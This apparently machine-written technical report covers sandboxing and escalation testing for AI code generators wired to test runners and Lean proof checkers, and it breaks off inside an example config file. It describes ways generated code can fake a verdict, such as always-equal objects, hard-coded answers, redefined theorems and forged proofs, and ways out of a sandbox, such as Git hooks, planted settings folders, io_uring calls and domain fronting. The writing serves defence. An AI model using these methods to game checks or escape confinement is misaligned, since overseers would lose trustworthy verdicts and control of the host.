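# Sandboxing and capability-escalation testing for AI code generators connected to verification pipelines

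## How a code generator is connected to a checker, and what can go wrong

An AI code generator is a language model, or a program built around one, that writes code or formal mathematical proofs. Nobody can read everything it writes, so its users connect it to a checker, a program that accepts or rejects each output, such as a test runner or a proof checker. The verification pipeline is the whole process of taking the generator's text, building and running it, and recording the verdict.

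Checking generated code often means running it, and most of the danger comes from doing so. A program that the pipeline runs can delete files, copy passwords, tamper with the tests or never stop. Sandboxing means running the program while a layer outside it, usually the operating system, enforces limits on what it can do. Capability-escalation testing attacks those limits by having code inside the sandbox attempt a forbidden action, and the test passes only if the sandbox blocks it. A capability here is a running program's power to affect things outside itself, such as by writing a file or opening a connection. In writing about AI, the word usually means a model's skill. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses it more narrowly than this report does, for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object.

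### From text to verdict

Every pipeline follows much the same steps. The generator emits text, and the pipeline saves it to a file, builds it, runs or checks the result, and records a verdict. The output is inert until the build, because a delete command written by a model has no effect unless another program executes it. The important step to identify in any pipeline is therefore the one where untrusted code first executes.

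In model evaluations, the generated code tends to run during scoring. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a solving step, where the model produces its answer, from a scoring step, where the framework evaluates it. If scoring means wrapping the answer in unit tests and running them, the scorer needs the sandbox, and a team that isolates only the model leaves the machine that runs the code unprotected.

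*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then call the completed function and compare its answers with the correct ones. The researchers generated 200 attempts per problem, so the example run in OpenAI's *human-eval*, the software that accompanies the paper, executes 32,800 programs that nobody has read, in about 16 minutes.

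Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published an adapted copy of the part that executes the programs. The harness receives the function and its tests as one piece of program text. It starts a child process, moves it into a temporary directory, disables some dangerous Python functions, sets a timer, and passes the text to `exec`, the Python command that runs a string as a program. The child then writes a result into a list that it shares with the parent process: "passed" if `exec` returns without an error, "failed" if there is an error, or "timed out" if the timer expires. The parent waits one second longer than the time limit, then kills the child if it is still running. If the list is still empty, the parent also writes "timed out", so a program that crashes the interpreter gets the same label as an endless loop.

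Untrusted code first runs at the call to `exec`, in the same process as the tests that check it and the line that writes "passed". That result means only that no error reached the harness, so an incorrect function can pass. For example, if the function returns an object built to count as equal to anything, a test that compares it with the right answer will succeed.

### Building a Lean file and checking a proof

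In the second example untrusted code starts running earlier, and it is easier to miss. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant: a user writes a theorem and its proof, and the software checks the proof mechanically. The final check belongs to the proof kernel, a small program that tests whether a finished proof follows the rules of Lean's logic. (The operating-system kernel, the core of the operating system, is unrelated.)

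Lean processes a file one command at a time, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. It parses each command, elaborates it, and has the proof kernel check the result. Elaboration translates the user's convenient notation into a much simpler core language. Most of the ingenuity in this step is in tactics, small programs that construct proofs, and users can add their own. If no one is trying to cheat, the elaborator and tactics don't have to be correct, because the kernel checks the proof they produce.

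Building a file and checking a proof are different operations. The kernel checks a finished proof, which is data. Building produces that data, and it includes running code from the file. Elaborating a command can involve arbitrary input and output, so a file may contain a metaprogram (code that runs during the build and can construct proofs or other declarations) that also reads a password file or contacts a server. Lean runs any initialization code in imported modules even earlier, before it elaborates the first command of the file that imports them. Both kinds of code can therefore do harm before the kernel has received any proof from the file.

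*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the user's system, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible." It also classes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, alongside code written to mislead. This is only a working assumption about which checks to apply, and it seems right for output that nobody has read.

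A proof that the kernel accepts can still be worthless because of the axioms it uses, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, gives a two-line example that declares as an axiom that `False` holds and then proves 2 = 5. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are known to be consistent. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean turns it into a further axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. A person who sets a theorem for others to prove can legitimately put `sorry` where the proof will go. The example for Comparator, a tool that judges untrusted proofs, states its challenge this way on Reservoir, Lean's package registry.

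A `sorry` left in a finished proof is a gap that is easy to overlook, because the editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including those inherited through other theorems. Any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation.

This is good protection against mistakes, but not against a metaprogram that adds theorems without the kernel checking them. A separate tool, lean4checker, addresses that case by reading the `.olean` files that the build wrote to disk and rechecking their declarations with the kernel. It does not validate the format of those files, however, so an attacker can craft one with invalid pointers or corrupt text.

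### Three kinds of harm

Harm to the host means harm to the machine or anything it can reach, including files, secrets and the network. Chen and colleagues built their sandbox to stop generated programs from modifying a host or network, gaining lasting access to it, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. A program can do some of this damage without breaking in. Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program work with data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A program that is allowed to read a private file and open a network connection is therefore unconfined.

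Generated code can make the checker's verdict false without damaging the machine. The function that returns an always-equal object does this. Code can also alter the test file, forge a proof, or replace a build product so that the checker examines something other than what its owner intended. An earlier version of Comparator's instructions, copied by Ecosyste.ms, tells users not to compile the untrusted solution beforehand, because compiling it might change the trusted file that states the theorem. Comparator would then check for a proof of a different statement.

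A checker's verdict depends heavily on what other code runs in its process. The July release note *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) records a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's own process could use the bug to get any theorem past the kernel. The developers fixed it but did not count it as a new line of attack. A metaprogram in that position already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted, and the kernel's small size gives little protection against code that can access its memory.

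Harm to availability means that the pipeline stops working because a program loops forever, exhausts the memory or fills the disk. The Python harness has a parameter for a memory limit, but Hugging Face's copy doesn't set it, so no limit applies. Lean's type checker can also fail to terminate, although the developers know of this only in code written to provoke it. From outside, such a case looks the same as a very slow proof.

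Host and availability harm can occur without intent. Chen and colleagues considered executing these programs a security risk because the intent behind public code is unknown and generated programs are often incorrect. Codex, the model they were testing, solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt, so about seven in ten attempts were wrong. Models have improved greatly since, but a pipeline that runs tens of thousands of programs will still run some incorrect ones. For example, a clean-up routine might compute the wrong path and delete the wrong directory, or a loop might never meet its exit condition and run until something kills it. Ordinary statements can cause this harm because the program already has access to the files and memory.

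A false acceptance is usually harder to cause than a false rejection. A mistaken function fails its tests, and the kernel rejects a mistaken proof, so code that gets a wrong answer accepted generally has to be tailored to the particular checker. Thin tests also pass wrong functions, but that is a fault in the tests. False rejections can happen by accident. OpenAI warns that correct programs may fail when the system runs out of memory, so one program that uses too much memory can cause correct programs running alongside it to be rejected.

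### The security vocabulary

A process is a running program with its own private memory. To affect anything outside that memory, it must make a system call, which is a request to the operating-system kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. Python functions and Lean metaprograms both have to open files this way, even though their source code looks very different, so the system call is a natural place to put a control.

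The operating-system kernel decides such requests largely based on the process's identity, its open files and the policies in force, regardless of the code's purpose. Ambient authority is the power a process has merely because of who started it and where. On Linux, as AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* explains, a child process normally inherits its parent's user identity, open files and environment variables, which often hold passwords or access keys. A generated function that a researcher tests on a personal laptop can therefore read more or less what the researcher can. Rabin and colleagues report, as an anecdotal observation, that researchers do run such code on laptops with few or no protections. EvalScope, a benchmarking framework, runs HumanEval programs in the local environment by default, though its developers strongly recommend a sandbox.

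Least privilege is the opposite policy, under which a process gets only the powers its task requires. A function that adds up the odd numbers in a list needs some processor time and a little memory, but not network access.

Such a policy can be written as a denylist, which permits everything it does not name, or as an allowlist, which forbids everything it does not name. The Python harness uses a denylist. Before running the generated code, it replaces `os.system`, `os.fork`, `subprocess.Popen` and several dozen other functions with `None`. The list omits Python's ordinary `open`, so the code can still overwrite any file that the user's account can write to, and it also omits network sockets. The programmers knew this and warned in the code that the guard is "NOT a security sandbox". Chen and colleagues used an allowlist for the firewall around their own sandbox, blocking all connections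 except those needed to control the experiment. Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice. If somebody forgets an entry, a legitimate program breaks and its owner complains, whereas a gap in a denylist produces no complaint until someone uses it.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, so its size depends on the guarantee. Checking a Lean proof written in good faith relies mainly on the proof kernel. If the proof uses native evaluation, compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it, so the compiler must also be trusted. According to the Lean Language Reference, when Comparator checks a proof written to deceive it, the guarantee depends on Lean's logic being sound, Comparator's own code and the sandbox working correctly, the checkers in use not all sharing a bug, and the theorem statement containing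 no human error.

Protections can also fail to start. A system fails closed if it then refuses to run, and fails open if it runs without the protection. AI Engineer describes a case of each. Under the Open Container Initiative's standard for containers (groups of processes with a restricted view of the machine), a container must not be created if its configured limits can't be applied. AppArmor, a Linux module that confines programs according to profiles, leaves programs unconfined if an administrator switches it on without loading a profile. Failing open is more worrying in a pipeline, because every test still passes and nothing looks wrong. OpenAI's programmers used a crude method to make their harness refuse by default. They commented out the line that executes generated code, so a fresh copy runs none of it until the user edits the file containing the warning.

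### Five measures

Five measures are common in pipelines designed to limit these harms. A source-only gate reads the generated code and rejects listed constructs. A sandbox profile defines what a process may read, write, execute and contact, and the operating system enforces it. A resource budget limits the memory, processes or model calls the work may use, and a timeout limits how long it may take. A malformed-output test gives the next stage input that breaks the format or internal rules it assumes, to check whether it rejects the input cleanly.

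| Measure | What it observes | When it acts | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only gate | The text or syntax tree of the generated code | Before the build | Any of the three, but only through constructs on its list |
| Sandbox profile | Attempts to read, write, execute or connect | At each attempt, during build and run | Host; also verdict, if the tests and trusted files are out of the program's reach |
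| Resource budget | Consumption of memory, processor time, processes, output, model calls or tokens | When consumption reaches the limit | Availability |
| Timeout | Elapsed time | At the deadline | Availability |
| Malformed-output test | The response of the checker, or another later stage, to broken input | Before the pipeline goes into use, and after changes to it | Verdict; also availability, if broken input can crash or hang the checker |

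Capability-escalation tests test the sandbox profile in roughly the same way that malformed-output tests test the checker. Of the five measures, only the source-only gate can stop a program before any of its code runs. The gate also takes little compute, which explains much of its appeal, but it cannot restrict the program once the build begins.

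## Checks that read only the source code

A source-only check parses the generated code into a syntax tree, in which every import, function call and assignment is a node, and compares the nodes with a list of forbidden constructs. A cruder check searches the text for forbidden words without parsing it. If the check finds no match, the pipeline runs the program, usually as an ordinary process with all the permissions of the account that started it.

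### A gate, step by step

Melder's *The codegen room*, a tutorial for a Python framework in which AI agents add code to a running system, documents one such gate. The framework first parses the submitted source and rejects anything that isn't valid Python. It then runs seven checks in a fixed order, covering the structure of the syntax tree, imports, built-in functions, the names the code uses, access to attributes, reflection (code that inspects or alters a program's own objects) and code that generates more code. By default, the gate refuses every import and 13 built-in functions. Three of these, `eval`, `exec` and `compile`, can turn a string into code that the gate hasn't checked. Others, such as `getattr`, look up part of an object by a name that the program computes as it runs. The gate stops at the first failed check and sends the agent the reason.

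The tutorial tests three small programs. `result = 2 + 2` passes. A program that imports `socket`, Python's networking module, fails the import check. The third program, `result = eval('1 + 1')`, parses correctly, has an acceptable structure and imports nothing, but the third check rejects it with the message "Builtin 'eval' is not allowed in this codegen mode". The rejected program is harmless, since it would only have set `result` to 2.

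The rule is still sensible, because `eval` applied to a string from elsewhere could do almost anything. A programmer could let this program pass by changing the rule to allow strings that contain only arithmetic. But another harmless program might compute its string, and the gate would then have to determine the result without running the computation.

### Why the text does not settle the behaviour

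No gate can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete a file. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given calculation ever finishes. We would add a command that deletes a file to the end of a program that only calculates, so the new program would delete the file exactly when the calculation finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation. The same argument applies to sending out a password or tampering with a test. A gate that gives an answer for every program must therefore let some harmful programs through or refuse some harmless ones.

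The designer can choose which of these errors to make. Refusing everything that the gate can't prove harmless is safe. In a language with only numbers and plus signs, this rejects no harmless programs, but in Python or JavaScript it rejects many useful ones, because they contain something the gate can't prove harmless. Designers who want to let more of these programs through use a denylist instead, and accept that some harmful programs will also pass.

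A denylist has to cover every way to perform the forbidden act. Python has many ways to start a program or write a file, each installed package adds more, and a new release of the language can add others after the list is written. Checking for names is also an unreliable way to detect what code can do. A program can build a function's name by joining two strings, so the full name never appears in the source. It can also get a dangerous function from a harmless-looking object that holds a reference to it.

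### HumanEval: a guard inside, a sandbox outside

OpenAI's HumanEval harness, from 2021, shares this weakness even though it doesn't read the source text. Its guard, `reliability_guard`, runs inside the Python process and also works on names, setting `os.system` and other functions to `None`. According to a comment in Hugging Face's copy, the guard is meant to keep generated code from interfering with the test, for example by killing other processes or removing files.

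The guard only hides the usual names for the functions that delete directories. The process can still delete directories throughout, as the harness's own clean-up shows. The harness has to delete its temporary directory at the end, which the guard would prevent, so it saves `shutil.rmtree`, `os.rmdir` and `os.chdir` in variables beforehand and restores them after the generated program has finished.

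The inner timeout is weak for a related reason. Its timer belongs to the same process as the generated code, and when it expires, the harness raises an exception at whatever line the program has reached. Careless code often wraps the body of a loop in a catch-all `except` clause, which can catch the timeout exception and let the loop continue. The parent process ends the loop a second later with a kill that the program cannot catch.

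The harness puts the model's completion before the tests in the text it executes, as another copy of the file on Hugging Face shows. Any changes the completion makes to the Python process are therefore already in place when the tests begin.

The programmers thought it "highly unlikely that model-generated code will do something overtly malicious", according to a comment beside the `exec` call in a copy of the code hosted by Imperial College London. That was a fair judgement about the models of 2021, and OpenAI left users to supply a stronger sandbox.

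OpenAI's sandbox used gVisor, an open-source program for isolating untrusted software. Chen and colleagues chose it because container runtimes such as Docker can share the host's resources with containers, so a malicious container could compromise the host. Their firewall used eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small filtering programs inside the operating-system kernel.

A program in an ordinary container makes system calls directly to the host's operating-system kernel. Linux features such as seccomp and Landlock can restrict which calls are permitted, but a bug in any permitted call may still let an attacker take control of the host. The developers of gVisor describe a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". A virtual machine avoids this problem by running a second, complete operating system, but it uses much more memory and is much less efficient.

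gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. This component, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of Linux's system calls, file systems, networking and process management in the language Go, and to the host it looks like an ordinary application. gVisor intercepts each system call from the sandboxed program, and the Sentry deals with it. If the program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in a table of its own and the host takes no part. If one sandboxed program is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may have to ask the host to pause it, but it does so with a call of its own and never passes on the program's call. A filter also restricts the Sentry, in most configurations forbidding it to start programs or open connections on the host. A companion process, the Gofer, has slightly more access and handles requests that the Sentry can't.

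gVisor's developers say that the Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, and that an attacker would have to exploit both to break out. They are describing their own product, but a user can at least check that the substitute kernel is present by running `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log. Inside gVisor, it prints joke messages that the Sentry generates, such as "Gathering forks...". A pipeline could run the same command before each batch to make sure that the sandbox has not failed open.

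gVisor and the Python guard are therefore different kinds of protection. The guard sits in the same memory as the code it restricts, and it works only when that code asks for a function by its usual name. gVisor acts on the system call, which the code has to make no matter how it found the function.

gVisor doesn't stop attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor, and sandboxed code can still reach whatever the operator puts in the sandbox. In HumanEval that includes the tests, so gVisor protected OpenAI's machines but didn't prevent code from faking the test results, and the always-equal object would have passed there too. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, the UK government's version of the benchmark, keeps an outer layer and demonstrates sandboxing of untrusted model code.

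### Banned words in Lean proofs

In Lean, a source-only gate can be a simple list of banned words. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) described a pipeline for testing AI models on 297 unsolved conjectures that Google DeepMind had collected in Lean. The pipeline rejected any file that contained one of 19 banned tokens, including `sorry`, `admit` (another placeholder for a missing proof) and `native_decide` (a tactic that relies on native evaluation). It also treated every compiler warning as an error and ran `#print axioms`, but both of these checks need the build, so only the token list is source-only. Hatfield could afford to run only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the full set. The pipeline accepted one proof, for what the benchmark listed as Green's Problem 24. The model took 178 seconds to produce it.

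Other Lean users soon found problems. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the theorem was a trivial bound already known in the literature, not an open research problem as labeled. Inspecting the proof could not have revealed this. Adomas Baliuka objected to the name "zero trust" because Lean code can appear to prove a theorem without doing so, in ways this pipeline would miss. He knew of no language model that had cheated on a benchmark like this, but thought it might happen eventually, especially if models train on direct feedback from the proof assistant. Hatfield agreed that the name didn't fit the first version and decided to add Comparator.

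He acknowledged redefinition as one of the gaps. A file can give a familiar word or symbol a new meaning before it states the theorem, so that the statement looks like the benchmark's but is much easier to prove. Lean files are full of definitions, and a list of banned words can't exclude them all. A checker has to compare the finished statement with the original, which it can only do after the build.

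According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, this tool for checking submitted Lean proofs compares two compiled files, one with the trusted statements and one with the submission. It has the proof kernel recheck the declarations in both, then confirms that each theorem has the same name and type in both files and that the submission depends only on the three standard axioms.

Even so, its developers suggest that users may want to scan the source for the keywords `implemented_by`, `extern` and `noncomputable` and ban them, because they are difficult to detect in compiled files. `implemented_by` makes Lean run a different function from the one its proofs are about. `extern` does something similar with a function from outside Lean, typically written in C. `noncomputable` marks a definition for which Lean produces no executable code.

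These keywords matter most when the task is to write a program and prove it correct. With `implemented_by`, a valid proof can be about a function that never runs. In pure mathematics, banning `noncomputable` would do more harm than good, since legitimate work with the real numbers uses it constantly. The developers leave the decision to the user.

The same page also recommends compiling the submission in a sandbox. SafeVerify's users may therefore need both a gate to catch what the compiled file doesn't show and a sandbox to contain what happens while Lean produces that file.

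### Two evaluators that filtered source and failed

Many applications let users type a short formula and must compute it without giving them control of the machine. In 2026 maintainers reported serious faults in two components that do this, simpleeval and n8n. The reports concern formulas written by people, but a formula written by a model would go through the same filter. The scores below come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

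simpleeval is a Python library that parses a formula and computes it node by node, refusing names and functions on its list. The application decides which objects a formula may use. According to OSV's *GHSA-44vg-5wv2-h2hg* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, those objects could themselves hold references to dangerous modules, and a formula could reach the modules through them. A formula could also pass a dangerous function to a safe one, which would then call it. The fault scores 9.8 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 8.7 under version 4.0, and it affected every release before 1.0.5. How much danger an application was in depended on what it had passed in. One that supplied only numbers would have exposed no modules in this way. The recommended workaround is to wrap risky objects so that a formula can't reach what lies behind them, which means controlling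 access to the object and no longer relying on a list of names.

n8n is a platform for automating work across other services, and its users write small JavaScript expressions in their workflows. Its original evaluator changed the syntax tree of each expression to block dangerous references, then ran the result without isolation. The maintainers announced a critical fault in December 2025. As GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025) records, a logged-in user could run arbitrary code with the privileges of the n8n process, because expressions could run in a context "not sufficiently isolated from the underlying runtime".

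The maintainers patched it, and more holes followed:

- In January the security firm JFrog disclosed another escape from the evaluator, with a score of 9.9 in The Hacker News' *Two High-Severity n8n Flaws Allow Authenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026).
- On 4 February GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) reported "additional exploits" since the December fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, gives a score of 9.4 and classes the fault as improper control of dynamically managed code resources.
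- Later that month the maintainers patched further exploits, which OSV's *CVE-2026-27577* describes in almost the same words. The score was again 9.4. The researcher who found the fault traced it to a missing case in the code that rewrites the syntax tree, according to The Hacker News' *Critical n8n Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and Exposure of Stored Credentials* (2026).
- In July NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* recorded another bypass of the filter in the original evaluator, which was still the default in the affected versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 8.9.
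- On 8 September Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) listed yet another escape from the expression filter.

That makes at least six disclosures in under nine months. An attacker who exploited the late-February fault could read n8n's encryption key and use it to decrypt every password and access key stored in the platform. Nathan Nehorai, a researcher on the January findings, said that subtle features of a language could defeat the filter even with several layers of validation, deny lists and controls on the syntax tree. In his cases, rarely used constructs and changes in the interpreter were enough to defeat it.

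People found these faults by looking for them, so they are weak evidence of how often a model's code would hit such a hole by accident, which is probably rare. But n8n's maintainers knew from December that their filter was under attack, had strong reasons to fix it, and were still finding gaps in September. A pipeline's owner who expects a home-made list of forbidden Python names to withstand a capable generator is assuming that they will do better than n8n's maintainers did.

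After the late-February fault, n8n's maintainers advised administrators who couldn't upgrade at once to temporarily let only trusted users edit workflows, or to run n8n with restricted operating-system privileges and network access. They have since changed how the server runs expressions. According to n8n's documentation, from version 2.35.0 it runs them by default in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. The maintainers plan to deprecate the old evaluator.

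### What a gate is good for

Source-only checks are most useful for enforcing a rule of the task when no one is trying to escape the sandbox. A sandbox profile can't catch a `sorry` in a Lean file, because Lean reads the same libraries and writes the same kind of output whether or not the proof is complete. A word scan finds the `sorry` immediately, without a build, although `#print axioms` is more reliable.

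Hard-coded answers are harder to catch. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and its description includes three examples with the answers 12, 9 and 0. A function could recognise those three lists and return the matching answers. It would pass any test that reused the examples, without making a forbidden system call. A gate could refuse every program that contains an expected answer as a constant, but it would then refuse the correct solution printed by Chen and colleagues, which uses the constant 0 as a starting index and again in a test for even numbers. It is better for the gate to flag such programs for closer inspection, and better still to use tests that the model has not seen.

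Gates also give useful feedback. Melder's error message identifies the offending function, so an agent can rewrite its code and try again before anything runs. A sandbox often reports only that the operating system denied an operation, perhaps deep inside a library. It makes sense to put the gate first, where it can reject obvious violations with little computation, and to run whatever passes in a sandbox designed on the assumption that the gate has missed something. Melder's developers likewise describe their own checks as "not a proof of safety on its own".

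### WebAssembly: starting with no powers

A check on code can give a firm guarantee if the language is restricted enough. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that web browsers and standalone runtimes can execute, and compilers can translate languages such as C and Rust into it. It has instructions for arithmetic, control flow, and reading and writing the memory of the program, called a module, but none for opening a file or a network connection. To open either, a module must call a function that the host supplies, and it must declare every such function in advance as an import.

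Before a module starts, the runtime validates it by checking that each instruction receives values of the right type and that every jump and call has a legitimate form. Like a source-only gate, validation reads the code without running it. It succeeds because checking whether a module follows the rules of its language is easier than predicting whether it will delete a file. Under those rules, the module can reach things outside itself only through its imports. If the host supplies no function for files, the module can't access them, whatever names or strings its code contains. If a program needs one directory, the host can grant access to only that directory.

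The imports therefore work as an allowlist, whereas Python code can do anything its process can do, except for the dangerous operations that a source filter catches.

The guarantee still depends on the runtime having no serious bugs and on the host limiting what it supplies. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported research from that year's hacker conference on flaws in sandboxes built with Pyodide, a version of the Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The flaws affected seven products and could expose sensitive resources on the host. Untrusted code can therefore still escape from a product that uses WebAssembly, and the product's owner has to test the whole system. WebAssembly also requires the program and everything it calls to be in that format. That is hard for coding tools that run ordinary shell commands, compilers and package managers on a developer's machine, so they rely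 on the operating system to confine those programs without modifying them.

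## Operating-system sandbox profiles in coding tools

In coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and Anthropic's Claude Code, a language model generates a shell command, and the tool runs it on the developer's machine and returns the output to the model, which then generates the next command. Without a sandbox, each command runs with all the permissions of the developer's account.

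The tool can ask the developer to approve each command, but someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation from May 2026, lists this "approval fatigue" as one of the reasons for confining commands. A developer who does read the command may still not know what it will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings name, and the agent may have just rewritten that script.

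In its October 2026 documentation, Anthropic distinguishes Claude Code's permission rules from its sandbox. Permission rules check the text of a command before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, whatever the command does. For shell commands, permission rules are in effect source-only gates, and like other such gates they can miss a different spelling of the same command. For example, a user can list commands that should run outside the sandbox. The entry `docker *` matches `docker` followed by anything, but not `/usr/local/bin/docker`, which starts the same program. The mismatch is harmless here because the command stays in the sandbox, but in a list of forbidden commands it would let the command run.

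### What the tools allow by default

| | Codex (April to July 2026) | Claude Code (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for local commands | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Reading | The whole file system, on Linux | The whole computer, except paths the user denies |
| Writing | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
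| Network | None | Through a proxy that starts with no allowed domains and asks the user about new ones |
| Outside the sandbox | Commands the user approves to run there | Built-in file tools, hooks, and servers that connect the agent to other tools |

Both tools therefore let commands read SSH keys and other credentials unless the user denies access to them. Anthropic recommends isolating both files and the network, because reading does less damage when a command can't send anything out. But Anthropic points out that isolation does not change what goes to the model. The model receives the command's output, so a command that prints a password also sends it to the company running the model.

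### Seatbelt on macOS

Codex translates a general policy, such as "read only" or "write in the workspace", into each operating system's own mechanisms. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) traces this translation through the code.

On macOS, both tools use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. A Seatbelt profile is a small program made of rules. A process applies the profile to itself, and the profile also binds the process's children, according to the Chromium developers' notes on confining the browser. The usual first rule is `(deny default)`, which refuses every operation that no other rule allows. Further rules can allow reading, writing under named folders, and connecting to chosen addresses. The kernel checks each operation as it happens. If it refuses one, the program gets an error such as "Operation not permitted" and either handles it or fails.

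Seatbelt checks the path when a write happens, so a rule can protect a file that doesn't exist yet. Protecting such a file is harder on Linux.

### Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* lists seven mechanisms that a developer can combine. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) reports that in November 2025, Codex used two of them, Landlock for files and seccomp for the network.

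Landlock lets a process without administrator rights restrict its own access to files. The process lists the folders it needs and what it may do in each, then passes the list to the operating-system kernel to enforce. From then on, the process and all its descendants can add restrictions but never remove them. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* dates the mechanism to Linux 5.13.

Landlock rules only grant access, so a process that may write to a project folder may also write to everything inside it. OpenAI ran into this limit in January 2026 with `.git`, the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records. That folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs on events such as the developer saving a new version. Generated code could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox when the developer later triggers it there.

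seccomp filters system calls. The kernel runs a small filter program on each call, and the filter can allow the call, return an error or end the process. It sees only the call's number and its raw arguments. When a program opens a file, the argument is the memory address where the file's name is stored, and the filter can't look there. Even if it could, another thread of the program might change the name between the check and the opening. seccomp can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it can't permit `notes.txt` and refuse `passwords.txt`.

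A system-call filter works better on network calls, because a plain number gives the type of connection. For example, a filter can refuse internet sockets and permit Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. But the designer still has to list the right calls. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the `io_uring` calls to those that Codex refuses when the network is off. `io_uring` lets a program queue operations, including network operations, without making the usual system call for each, so a filter that checks only the usual calls will miss them.

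Codex's filter has also been too strict. It stopped `cargo clippy`, a standard tool for checking Rust code, from communicating with its helper processes, and OpenAI loosened it in August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In December the developers permitted two more calls for exchanging messages. They argued in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025) that it is better to keep a dangerous open connection out of the process than to forbid the calls that might use it. That seems to me the right design only if the tool controls which connections the process inherits.

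Before installing the filter, Codex sets a flag that stops the process from gaining rights by starting a program that runs as administrator, such as `sudo`. The process can never clear this flag.

### Bubblewrap and namespaces

Since version 0.115, Codex has used a program called bubblewrap by default on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a documentation page from June 2026. Landlock remains as a legacy option. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap.

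Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the list of processes or the network. It builds the view first and then starts the command inside it. As OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes the sandbox in April, Codex uses it as follows:

1. It mounts the whole file tree read-only.
2. It mounts the writable folders on top, this time with writing allowed.
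3. It mounts protected folders inside them, such as `.git` and Codex's own settings folder `.codex`, read-only again.
4. It masks any files that the profile makes unreadable.
5. It gives the command a separate list of processes, so the command can't see the others on the machine.
6. If the profile forbids network access, it gives the command a network namespace with no outside connection.
7. It sets the flag against new privileges and applies the seccomp filter.

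This solves the `.git` problem, since a later mount covers part of an earlier one. But a mount needs something to cover, so if a project had no `.codex` folder, an agent could create one and write its own settings there. OpenAI fixed this in March 2026, and Codex now blocks the missing path by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` over it.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a separate package that can wrap the whole of Claude Code. On Linux, it builds its list of protected paths once, at launch. Anthropic warns that the list doesn't cover repositories the agent creates or downloads later, and advises users to review the files in them after an unattended run.

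### A proxy as the only way out

Many builds download packages, so they can't run with the network off. Both tools can send build traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist before making the connection. The sandbox has to block all other routes, or a command could bypass the proxy.

On Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a network namespace that has no outside connection and reaches the proxy through a Unix socket. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Codex uses a similar relay on Linux, which fails closed if there is no valid proxy to reach. Once the relay is running, seccomp stops the command from creating Unix sockets. In April 2026, Codex's developers also protected the relay's memory, which another process belonging to the same user could potentially have read or changed. OpenAI's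 proxy blocks every request if no domains are allowed.

Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect at all. That is inconvenient, but it fails in the safe direction.

Claude Code's proxy checks the host name that a command supplies against the allowlist, and by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. A command may therefore be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one served by the same provider, a technique called domain fronting. Allowing a broad service such as `github.com` also gives the command somewhere to upload stolen data.

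An allowed name can also lead to the wrong machine. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to, even one on the developer's own computer. It now refuses most local addresses. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI says the check can't fully prevent an attacker from changing the address afterward. The allowed service itself can also provide a way out of the sandbox, as it did in one of the evaluation failures described later.

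### A profile, rule by rule

OpenAI's *Permissions* documents a format for Codex profiles that was still in beta in July 2026. The profile below uses that format for a job that builds generated code and runs its tests.

```toml
default_permissions = "build-and-test"

[permissions.build-and-test.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
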